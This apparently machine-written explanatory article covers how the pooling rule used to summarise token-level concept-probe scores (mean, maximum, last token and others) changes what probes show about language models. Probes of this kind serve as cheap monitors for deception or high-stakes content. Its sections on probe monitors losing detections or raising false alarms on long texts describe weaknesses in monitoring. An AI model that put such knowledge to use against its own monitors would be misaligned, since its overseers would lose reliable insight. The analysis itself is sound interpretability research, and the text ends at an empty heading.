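# How the choice of readout statistic changes what concept probes claim about neural networks

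## What does a concept probe read, and what is a readout statistic?

A concept probe is a simple function, usually a linear one, that turns a neural network's internal activations into a score for a named concept, such as deception or anger. Researchers use probes to learn what information a network carries at each stage of its computation and, more recently, to build monitors for language models that take little compute to run. A network produces separate activations for each token in a text, so a researcher who wants one score for the whole text must choose how to summarise many numbers, such as by taking their mean, their maximum or the value at the last token. The rule that produces the final score is the readout statistic. Researchers studying the same concept in the same network with the same texts can reach different conclusions if they choose different readout statistics.

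### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. In simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the sum for layer ℓ as:

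h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) update then transforms each position separately. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, produces 40,000 activations for a text of 500 tokens, each with thousands of coordinates.

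Through attention, the activation at the last token contains information from the tokens before it, so this single position can be informative about the whole text. However, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that this information is compressed and filtered.

### Early probes

Probing predates today's language models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network. In ResNet-50, the classifiers' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the top. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, probed for concepts chosen by the user instead of the network's own output classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations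 for images of a concept, such as stripes, from activations for random images, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They then measured how much a small step along that vector changed the network's "zebra" output. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself. Their control task gave every word a random label, which a probe could only memorise. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this kind of control, subtracting the performance of probes trained on altered labels.

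### One text through a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for the concept "high stakes", meaning that a conversation points to possible significant harm. Their procedure shows the usual steps, which are illustrated below with a fictional sentence, "Please check the gas leak today", and fictional scores.

Building a probe starts with labelled texts. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages and rate the stakes from 1 to 10. They discarded messages rated 4 to 7, messages GPT-4o rated with low confidence, and messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". The labels limit what the probe's score can mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025)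 observes that a probe can only find a concept that somebody has defined precisely enough to label.

The next step is to choose a layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B using cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

The researcher then estimates a direction, the vector onto which the probe projects activations. The simplest estimator subtracts one class mean from the other:

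w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation over examples with the concept, and μ₀ is the average over examples without it. Logistic regression instead chooses w and a constant b so that, for an activation a, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))) is as close as possible to 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for examples without it. The resulting w depends on how the examples spread around their class means as well as on the means themselves.

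When the two classes lie far apart, the estimators can give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, but for honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, it was 0.80. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found concepts, including threat severity and causation, for which logistic regression still performed well but the difference of means did worse, even though the information was present and linear. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) nevertheless uses the difference of means, arguing that its direction has a stronger causal link to the network's output. Which estimator is better may therefore depend on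 what the researcher wants to claim.

With a direction in hand, the researcher projects each token's activation onto it to get a token score:

sₜ = w·aₜ + b

Suppose the six tokens of the example score 0, 1, 0, 2, 6 and 0, with the 6 on "leak". A pooling rule combines them. McKenzie and colleagues compared six:

| Pooling rule | Formula for n token scores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1.5 |
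| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 6 |
| Last token | sₙ | 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k over all starting points i | 4, for a window of k = 2 |
| Softmax | Σ αₜsₜ, with αₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) | 4.6, for φ = 2 |
| Attention | Σ αₜsₜ, with αₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·aⱼ) | 2.9, for weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 |

The rolling mean detects a high-scoring passage rather than a single high-scoring word; McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens. Softmax pooling weights each token by its own score, and the result moves from near the maximum to near the mean as φ increases. Attention pooling takes its weights from a second vector, q, trained together with w, so a token can have a large weight without a high score.

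In the last step, the researcher compares the pooled number with a reference. For a yes-or-no answer, the reference is a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* places the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two classes, while logistic regression sets it through the constant b. For other purposes, the researcher may compare the number with scores on ordinary text or scores along random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions to estimate how strong a relationship chance alone would produce.

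With a threshold of 3, three of the six rules would classify the example sentence as high-stakes and the other three would not, because the maximum depends on one token and the mean depends on all of them. A careful researcher would set a separate threshold for each rule, which removes differences of scale, but two rules can still rank the same texts differently.

### Where the readout statistic begins

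The readout statistic covers the last two steps: the pooling rule, and the unit and baseline (or threshold) used to interpret the pooled number. The texts, layer and direction estimator are chosen earlier, so a study can hold them fixed and change only the readout. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that activations at the last token separate its labels better than max pooling over the tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses the last token by default and, for one model, adds the average score over all prompt tokens. Sarfati and colleagues use "readout function" for the linear map applied after pooling, which is the direction, not the readout statistic.

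In practice, one of these choices can depend on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) lists the estimator, the layer and the treatment of tokens as separate design decisions, but it first picked the five best layers for logistic regression with token averaging, then compared the alternatives only on those layers. This could have excluded a layer that suited last-token readings before it was tested with them.

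Pooling can also happen before the probe's direction is fitted. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of pooling rules, pools the activations of each passage into one vector and then fits the probe to those vectors, so a new pooling rule produces a new direction. McKenzie and colleagues also train a new probe for each rule. Part of a reported pooling effect may therefore come from a change of direction, unless the researcher kept the direction fixed. For a fixed direction, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring the tokens and then averaging the scores. The order can matter for the maximum, because the largest token score comes from one token, whereas a coordinate-by-coordinate maximum of the activations can produce a vector that no token had.

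### How well the scores separate texts

Klein (2026) notes in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that the usual evidence for a probe is decodability, which is how well its scores predict concept labels on held-out data (examples not used in training). Success on the training examples proves very little because activations have so many coordinates. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), which had far more dimensions than training examples, logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested.

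Most recent papers measure decodability by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose three high-stakes texts score 5, 3 and 2, and three low-stakes texts score 4, 1 and 0. The text with 5 scores above all three low-stakes texts, and the texts with 3 and 2 each score above two. The high-stakes text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible high-stakes and low-stakes pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

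AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 100 to each leaves it unchanged. This makes it useful for comparing pooling rules whose raw scores have different scales, but a high AUROC does not provide a threshold. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On evaluation data, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes texts when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts.

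### Four claims that rest on probe scores

The most modest conclusion in probe papers is that the concept **can be decoded** from a layer. This is a claim about a collection of texts, and AUROC on held-out examples supports it directly. The claim depends on the pooling rule, since AUROC ranks pooled scores, but not on the unit or the threshold. Its wording can suggest more than decodability. For example, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) plots "concept presence" across the layers of an image classifier, where presence means the validation accuracy of probes at each layer.

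A researcher who claims that a concept is present in a particular text needs a threshold with a known error rate, because the claim is about a single case. The pooling rule also has to fit what the researcher means by "present". A maximum suits the claim that the concept occurs somewhere in the text, and a mean suits the claim that it runs throughout. A last-token score suits neither claim until someone has shown that the final activation summarises the text before it.

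Whether a concept is more present in one place than another depends on the unit and the baseline. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, defines both for individual neurons, using Python constructs as the concepts. For each neuron, Wilam measures the mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ of its activation on ordinary code at each kind of position, and restates an activation x as z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀. A difference of 2 in z is then twice the neuron's ordinary spread. Wilam also draws the whole set of prompts twice from the same distribution to measure how much a reading changes when only the concept's surroundings change. A bare difference between two pooled probe scores has neither a unit nor an estimate of noise, so a reader cannot tell whether it is large or small.

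Some papers also claim that the network uses the concept to produce its output. No pooling rule or threshold can establish this, because a probe may pick up information that later layers ignore. Barez and colleagues accept probing as evidence that a network encodes a property, but not that "the model uses" it. Sharkey and colleagues would treat probe results as hypotheses to test by intervening on the activations. In steering, one such test, the researcher adds the direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes. The evidence for use then depends on the direction, layer and token positions of the intervention, and the readout statistic matters only if probe scores guided those choices.

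## How can two summaries of the same activations disagree?

A concept can change a text's token scores in several ways, and each pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum, responds to some of these changes more than to others. In one text, a few tokens may score very high while the rest stay ordinary. In another, every token may score slightly higher than usual. The maximum would rank the first text above the second, but the mean could reverse that order.

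### A toy model of token scores

Suppose a text has T tokens. In a text without the concept (an "empty text"), each token score is independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a text with the concept, the noise is the same and the concept adds d to the scores of k tokens.

Adding d to k scores raises their mean by kd/T. The mean of T independent scores has a standard error of 1/√T, so the expected mean of the concept text lies above that of an empty text by

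(kd/T) / (1/√T) = kd/√T standard errors.

Only the product kd matters here. Adding 4 to four tokens has the same effect on the mean as adding 0.2 to eighty tokens.

The maximum works differently, because a concept token affects it only by scoring higher than the largest noise value. If Φ(c) is the probability that one noise score stays below c, the probability that all T of them do is Φ(c)^T. The largest of T scores usually lies near the value that one score in T exceeds. The chance that a normal score exceeds c shrinks roughly like exp(−c²/2), and setting this equal to 1/T gives

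c ≈ √(2 ln T).

The formula overestimates the maximum at ordinary lengths. For 400 tokens it gives 3.5, while the expected maximum is about 3.0. It does correctly predict that the largest noise value keeps rising slowly with length.

### Two texts in opposite orders

This example uses two texts of 400 tokens each. In text A, the concept adds 4 to the scores of four tokens at random positions. In text B, it adds 0.2 to the score of every token. The standard error of the mean score is 0.05 for both texts. The AUROC rows below compare each kind of text with texts that don't contain the concept.

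| | Empty text | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mean | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Expected maximum | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Expected last-token score | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AUROC of the mean | – | 0.71 | over 0.99 |
| AUROC of the maximum | – | over 0.99 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of the last token | – | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Text B's mean score is four standard errors above that of an empty text, while text A's is less than one standard error above it. The maximum reverses this order. The highest score among A's four concept tokens averages about 5.0, well above the noise, while B's highest score is a noise value plus 0.2.

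If a researcher drew many pairs of texts like A and B, B would have the higher mean in about 99% of pairs and A would have the higher maximum in about 99%, so the disagreement is not due to chance noise. The two rules rank the texts differently because having "more" of a concept can mean a higher average or a higher peak.

The last token is nearly useless for both texts. In A, it has only a 1% chance of being one of the four. In B, its score is raised by 0.2, which is small next to noise with a standard deviation of 1.

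The maximum of rolling means also depends on where the concept tokens are, unlike the plain mean and the plain maximum. With a four-token window, if A's four concept tokens are adjacent, the window over them has an expected mean of 4, while the largest window mean in an empty text is usually below 1.5. If the four tokens are far apart, no window contains more than one of them, and the concept adds at most 1 to any window's mean.

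### Few strong tokens or many weak ones

Statisticians call this detecting a sparse signal. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compared two ways to test whether any of p noisy measurements contains a signal. One adds up their squares, as analysis of variance does, and the other takes the largest absolute value. If only one measurement contains a signal, the sum of squares can detect it only if its size is p^(1/4) or more, while the maximum needs only about √(2 ln p). For a million measurements, these thresholds are about 32 and 5. A plain mean would need at least √p, or 1,000.

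In theory, as p grows, the sum of squares is close to optimal if more than about √p measurements contain a signal, and the maximum is optimal if fewer than about p^(1/4) do. For 400 tokens, these limits would be 20 and about 4.5 tokens, but this is only a rough guide because the theory is for very large p. Between the limits, neither statistic is best, and Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest one called higher criticism. It compares the number of scores above each possible cut-off with the number expected from noise alone, then takes the largest excess in standard deviations.

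The case against the maximum in this middle range depends on every signal having the same strength, as in the toy model. Li and Fithian (2020) let the strengths vary in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* and proved that the maximum is then optimal in the middle range too, provided that very strong signals are at least as common as they would be under a normal distribution. Concept tokens in real texts probably vary in strength, so the maximum may perform better than the toy model predicts.

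Some real concept scores look more like text A than text B. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored tokens from texts and images that people had labelled for concepts. On a set of images with labelled surfaces, tokens outside the concept had roughly normal scores centred on zero, much like the toy model's noise. Most tokens inside the concept had scores that overlapped with these. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those outside it. Across most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the concept passed it.

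Goldberg and colleagues also offer a mechanism, proving that an attention head that reads and writes along a concept's direction multiplies the gap between any two tokens' scores by a factor above 1. If a few tokens already score much higher than the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest, which would push those tokens further from the others over successive layers. The proof does not account for the initial unevenness.

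The pooling rule that best detects a concept is also not always the best one for measuring how much of a text the concept takes up. In the toy model, doubling the number of concept tokens in text A from four to eight doubles the expected mean, from 0.04 to 0.08, but raises the expected maximum only from 5.0 to 5.4. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, built ten-sentence paragraphs, varied how many sentences were about a company's environmental, social or governance practices, and checked whether a probe's score rose with that number. For mean-pooled probes, the rank correlation between score and number was between 0.82 and 0.93 across four models and three topics. For probes with whichever pooling rule had best classified single sentences, it was between 0.61 and 0.89.

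### Longer texts have larger maxima

An empty text's maximum rises with its length, because a high score from noise becomes more likely with more tokens. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of empty 100-token texts cause a false alarm. In the toy model, that threshold is 3.72. An empty text of T tokens then avoids a false alarm with probability 0.99^(T/100), which falls as T grows. The last two columns below show what happens if the researcher instead adjusts the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%.

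| Tokens | Expected maximum of an empty text | False alarms at a threshold of 3.72 | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Detection rate at that threshold for four tokens raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% | 3.72 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10% | 4.26 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% | 4.75 | 64% |

Adjusting the threshold fixes the false alarms but costs some detections, since the same four tokens have to stand out from more noise.

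A fixed threshold on the mean causes the opposite error. At 100 tokens, a threshold of 0.23 gives 1% false alarms. At 10,000 tokens, the standard error has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, so an empty text almost never reaches 0.23. But the probe would also miss nearly every text like B, whose mean stays close to 0.20, even though that is about 20 standard errors above the mean expected for an empty text.

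The same growth occurs inside language models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) studies attention scores, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. The paper assumes that N irrelevant items have independent normal scores, and shows that the score of the one relevant item must grow like √(2 ln N) for the model to keep finding it. N counts only items with a real chance of a high score, not every token. Likewise, if punctuation and common words never score high on a probe, a text's length overstates the number of chances for a false alarm.

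Comparisons between pooling rules can hide this effect if the texts are similar in length. Agarwal cut most PoolBench passages to between 300 and 500 tokens, and the toy model's noise maximum changes by less than 0.2 over that range. Deployed probes may run on far longer texts, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that even attention pooling gave too many alarms on long contexts.

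### Pooling before or after projection

With a fixed direction w and constant b, scoring and averaging can happen in either order, because projection is linear:

w·((a₁ + … + a_T) / T) + b = ((w·a₁ + b) + … + (w·a_T + b)) / T

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores, which also shows which tokens scored high.

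With the maximum, the order of pooling and scoring can matter. Suppose a text has two tokens, with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the direction w is (1, 1). Both tokens score 3, so the maximum score is 3. The coordinate-by-coordinate maximum of the activations is (3, 3), which scores 6. If w is (1, −1) instead, the tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is still 3, but the pooled vector scores 0. Pooling first can raise or lower the result, depending on the signs in w.

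Combining coordinates from different tokens can also be useful. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, do this on purpose to detect hallucinations, which are factual errors in a model's answers. Their detector computes features for each token, takes the largest value of each feature across the answer, and adds these values using learned weights. Two weak signs of an error in different parts of the answer can then both contribute to the score.

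The order matters even for the mean if the researcher refits the direction on the pooled activations. Suppose texts with the concept differ from the others in two ways. The concept shifts the activations of four of their 400 tokens by 4 along one axis, and a more formal style shifts those of all their tokens by 0.2 along a perpendicular axis. After mean pooling, the classes differ by 4 × 4/400 = 0.04 along the concept axis and by 0.2 along the style axis. The difference of means points mostly towards style, with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the concept axis. A direction estimated from the four concept tokens alone would have a similarity above 0.99 to that axis. The refitted probe would still separate the classes almost perfectly, but mostly by their style.

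Mean pooling can also weaken what a probe learns from sparse evidence. Fujikawa and Sato consider texts in which only s of T tokens are informative and the rest contribute nothing. They show that the squared size of the gradient, which is used to adjust the network's weights, is larger under max pooling by a factor of at least the order of (T/s)². With four informative tokens in 400, (T/s)² is 10,000. They do not claim that max pooling trains faster overall, since the result compares gradients at fixed weights.

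A fixed direction may suit only the tokens used to estimate it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* estimated directions from last-token activations, then used them to score every token and kept the largest score. This lowered AUROC by up to 0.10. The paper interprets the drop as evidence that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other positions, not as evidence against using the maximum. For mean pooling, the paper estimated new directions from the averaged activations, so that comparison changed both the pooling rule and the direction.

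A researcher can separate these effects by reporting results for each new pooling rule with both the old direction and a refitted one. The first result shows what the rule does to a given set of token scores, and the second shows how well the probe and the rule work together after refitting.

### When a concept changes only the spread

A concept could also make token scores more variable without changing their average. Suppose it raises the standard deviation of every score in a 400-token text from 1 to 1.5. The expected mean stays at 0, and the mean's AUROC is exactly 0.5. The expected maximum rises from 3.0 to 4.5, and the maximum's AUROC is about 0.99. A researcher who looked only at the maximum might conclude that a few tokens contain strong evidence of the concept, when the concept has changed the spread of every token's score. If the concept instead lowered the standard deviation to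 0.5, the expected maximum would fall to 1.5, and the maximum would rank texts with the concept below texts without it.

If the concept leaves the average activation unchanged along every direction, refitting the direction won't help a probe that compares class means. A statistic based on squares can still detect a change in the spread of the scores. In the example, the mean of the squared scores rises from 1 to 2.25, an increase of about 18 standard errors.

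Sarfati and colleagues use a learned version of this idea, called a covariance probe. It projects each activation onto two small sets of learned directions, multiplies the results, and averages the products over the text. If both sets contain only the same single direction, the probe computes the mean of the squared token scores.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often mean pooling hides such differences in text encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. For each pair of texts, they calculated

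(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

where d_μ is the distance between the texts' mean vectors and d_Σ is the distance between their covariances, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high value means that the two texts have similar means but different spreads. Over pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average was 0.396 for BERT, an older general-purpose language model, and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder trained to produce useful text vectors. Most of the trained encoders scored lower than the models they came from, because the token vectors within each text were packed more closely together. One scored higher, rising from 0.242 to 0.313.

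These results are reassuring for text encoders, but less so for concept probes. Researchers usually apply probes to language models that were not trained for mean pooling, and the BERT figure suggests that such models may lose more. The measure also covers general differences between texts, so it cannot show whether a particular concept changes the spread.

Two classes can also differ in how much activations vary from text to text, rather than from token to token within one text. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is steady across hate speech and highly variable across other texts, with the same average for both. The paper checked whether such a difference could explain why the two classes had such similar average activations, and concluded that the classes overlapped in spread as well. Comparing the spreads is a quick check to make before concluding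 that a network does not distinguish two classes.

### What the toy model leaves out

Real token scores are not independent. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found in two language models that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Correlation makes a mean less precise than its number of tokens suggests. If scores one token apart have a correlation of ρ, and scores τ tokens apart have a correlation of ρ^τ, the mean of T scores is about as precise as the mean of

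T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent scores. With ρ = 0.8, a text of 400 tokens is worth about 44 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and text B's lead over an empty text falls from 4 standard errors to 1.3. The noise maximum also falls somewhat, because correlated scores tend to stay closer together.

The size of this effect may depend on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the similarity between activations at different positions faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They attribute this to features that stay active over long stretches of text, and removing such features reduced the correlations. Both studies measured whole activations, so a particular probe's scores could be more or less correlated than their results suggest. Scores from a probe for a text's topic would probably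 stay correlated over longer distances than scores from a probe for a grammatical detail. Researchers can avoid guessing at these correlations by estimating the noise from the variation between whole texts, which already includes their effect.

The toy model also leaves out how attention carries information forward, which is why the last token performs so poorly in it. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sequences with a known hierarchy, in which hidden variables controlled pairs of tokens, groups of four, groups of eight and so on. In the second layer, the activation at the fourth token encoded the variable for the whole group of four, while the activation at the third token encoded only that token and the variable for the pair before it. How much a last token summarises may therefore depend on whether the text stops at the end of a natural unit.

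When a model carries information forward, a sparse signal can also become partly diffuse. Suppose text A's four concept tokens come together at the start of its second half, and the concept also adds 0.2 to each of the 196 tokens after them. The expected mean rises from 0.04 to 0.14, or from 0.8 to 2.8 standard errors above an empty text. The first 200 tokens still contribute only noise, because in most language models a token cannot receive information from later ones. Averaging over the second half alone would raise the difference to 3.9 standard errors. The choice of which tokens to pool can therefore matter as much as the formula for pooling them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares pooling rules over only the answer, not the question, when it tests for truthfulness, but over the whole review when it tests for sentiment.

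## How far do results move when only the pooling rule changes?

In the published comparisons, switching between common pooling rules usually changes average AUROC or accuracy by about 0.01 or 0.02, but the changes for some concepts are much larger. Switching also affects estimates of how much of a concept a text contains more than it affects yes-or-no classifications.

### The PoolBench ranking

Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three open models, using 37,693 passages. For each concept, the main test used about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it. For each rule, a probe fitted to four fifths of these passages scored the remaining fifth. These are the AUROCs for six of the rules, averaged over the concepts:

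| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

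The hierarchical mean splits a passage into four equal chunks, averages each chunk and then averages the four results. It came first, at 0.7799, and the last token came twelfth, at 0.7640. Agarwal estimates that differences between averages are reliable above about 0.015, so this lead of 0.016 is barely large enough to be reliable. The first token does no better than chance because it is a start marker that is the same for every passage.

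### Why the averages are so close

Six concepts are so easy to detect that the better pooling rules score about the same on them. The last token, the mean and the hierarchical mean all score above 0.97 in both Llama and Gemma on academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression, narrative and planning. For academic tone, the probe only has to distinguish abstracts of research papers from Reddit posts.

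Five other concepts (causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation) score around 0.4 under most rules. This leaves six concepts whose scores a better rule could plausibly raise. A gain of 0.05 on each would raise the average over all 17 by only 0.018.

Agarwal reports that the hierarchical mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on these six concepts. The paper's detailed results for Gemma mostly fall outside that range:

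| Concept | Last token | Mean | Hierarchical mean | Hierarchical mean minus last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.852 | 0.923 | 0.919 | +0.067 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.946 | +0.041 |
| Frustration | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.880 | +0.034 |
| Numerical precision | 0.947 | 0.972 | 0.970 | +0.023 |
| Deference | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.882 | +0.017 |
| Conditionality | 0.753 | 0.421 | 0.534 | −0.219 |

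Only toxicity is within the range, and this is also true in Llama. In that model, the last token also beats the hierarchical mean on film-review sentiment, 0.934 to 0.898, perhaps because reviews often end with a verdict.

Conditionality is the most surprising case. Its positive passages contain conditional wording, such as "if", and its negative passages are the same texts rewritten without it. Averaging over only the last four tokens gives an AUROC of 0.75 in Llama, 0.81 in Gemma and 0.80 in Mistral. Averaging over the whole passage gives between 0.41 and 0.42 in all three, which is below chance. A researcher's conclusion about whether a linear probe can decode conditionality would therefore depend on which tokens they averaged.

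A probe on the last four tokens may be detecting how passages end rather than conditionals. Rewriting a passage changes its length slightly, so the positive and negative versions may end at different points in a sentence, and the probe could learn that difference. Cutting both versions at the same sentence boundary would test this.

### Scores below chance

Many scores for the five hardest concepts are too far below 0.5 to be chance, although Agarwal describes these concepts as near chance and concludes that better pooling can't help with them. An uninformative probe's AUROC on 700 passages of each kind would have a standard error of about 0.015. Causation in Llama scores 0.408 with mean pooling, about six standard errors below 0.5. A small neural network trained on the same activations did even worse on all five concepts, by up to 0.18. Ordinary overfitting would move scores towards 0.5,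 not further below it.

The way the passages were made may explain this. For these five concepts, as for conditionality, each negative passage is a lightly edited copy of a positive one, so the two have almost the same activations. If a passage containing "because" is in the test set and its edited copy is in the training set, the probe has learned to give the copy a low score and will tend to give the test passage a low score too. The reverse happens when the edited copy is in the test set. Splitting the passages randomly into fifths would separate a pair about four times out of five.

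If this is the cause, the low scores are weak evidence about whether the activations contain the concepts. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split would remove the problem. But the explanation may be incomplete, because frustration also uses edited pairs and scores well above 0.8 under most pooling rules.

The five below-chance concepts strongly affect the ranking. In Gemma, the hierarchical mean leads the last token by an average of 0.019, and these five concepts account for 98% of that lead. Negation's AUROC, for example, rises from 0.37 to 0.48, which counts as a large improvement even though both scores are below chance. Over the other twelve concepts, the hierarchical mean leads by an average of less than 0.001 in Gemma, and the last token leads by about 0.009 in Llama. Both twelve-concept averages depend heavily on conditionality. Without it, the hierarchical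 mean leads by 0.021 in Gemma and 0.009 in Llama.

### Did only the pooling rule change?

PoolBench is meant to vary only the pooling rule. The paper says that the main scores come from a logistic regression probe, but also that the direction estimator is fixed to the difference of means. The scores seem to come from the difference of means, because the 19 scores in the main ranking average 0.7373, exactly the figure Agarwal gives for that estimator in a separate comparison. The figure for logistic regression is 0.7313. The estimator therefore probably stayed the same, although a new direction was fitted for each pooling rule.

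The choice of layer may have favoured the mean and similar rules over the last token. For each model, Agarwal used the layer where the mean performed best, so as not to favour the eventual winner, but the last token might do better at another layer. The results at different layers have rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, which Agarwal uses to argue that the layer hardly matters. These correlations don't show that the pooling rules keep the same order, because they cover all 323 combinations of concept and rule. If planning scores near 1 and causation near 0.4 at every layer, the correlation will be high even if the order of the rules changes.

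Some rules also don't behave as their definitions imply:

- The hierarchical mean should be almost identical to the mean. With 401 tokens, the chunks have 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, so a token in the last chunk counts about 3% more than the others. It is hard to see how this could raise conditionality in Gemma from 0.42 to 0.53.
- Two rules share the same definition, the activation of the first token, but one averages 0.502 and the other 0.663.
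- One rule is supposed to pick a single token at random. On film reviews in Gemma it scores 0.921, against 0.922 for the mean of the whole review. The code may be averaging a sample of tokens instead.

The comparison between the plain mean and the last token is therefore easier to interpret than the winner's lead. The plain mean is ahead by 0.006 on average, but behind in Llama. The significance test compares average ranks and requires a difference of 8.1 places. By the published ranks, the hierarchical mean meets this threshold, at 8.4 places above the last token, but the plain mean falls short, at 6.2.

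Agarwal also concludes that the direction estimator matters about nine times as much as the pooling rule. That ratio compares the gap between the best and worst of four estimators (0.147) with the gap between the first and twelfth of 19 pooling rules (0.016). The worst estimator is a version of representation engineering. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.278. The two most familiar estimators, difference of means and logistic regression, differ by 0.006, as do the two most familiar pooling rules, the mean and the last token. Which choice matters more depends on which alternatives a researcher would seriously consider.

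### Good detection, weak steering

Agarwal also used the directions for steering. A separate classifier counted the output tokens that expressed the concept, and the steering score was the change in their share. Most average scores were within 0.05 of zero. Differences between pooling rules were typically 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal considers barely distinguishable from the randomness of text generation.

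A direction with high AUROC could still steer the model the wrong way. In Llama, mean pooling separated bureaucratic passages from others perfectly, but steering with the resulting direction made the language less bureaucratic (a score of −0.095). The pooling rule that ranked second for detection had steering scores near or below zero in Llama and Gemma.

Agarwal attributes the weak steering to a fundamental limit in how the models represent these concepts. Llama's results may have a simpler explanation. The chosen layer was the last of 32, so a direction added there can affect the next word, but no later layer can process it. In Mistral, the chosen layer was near the middle, and some effects were larger, both positive and negative. The last-token direction for bureaucratic language scored 0.156 there, against 0.009 in Llama. Gemma's results were also weak at a layer about two thirds of the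 way up, so the choice of layer can't explain everything. Repeating the steering at several layers would better test whether there is a fundamental limit.

### Comparisons on other concepts

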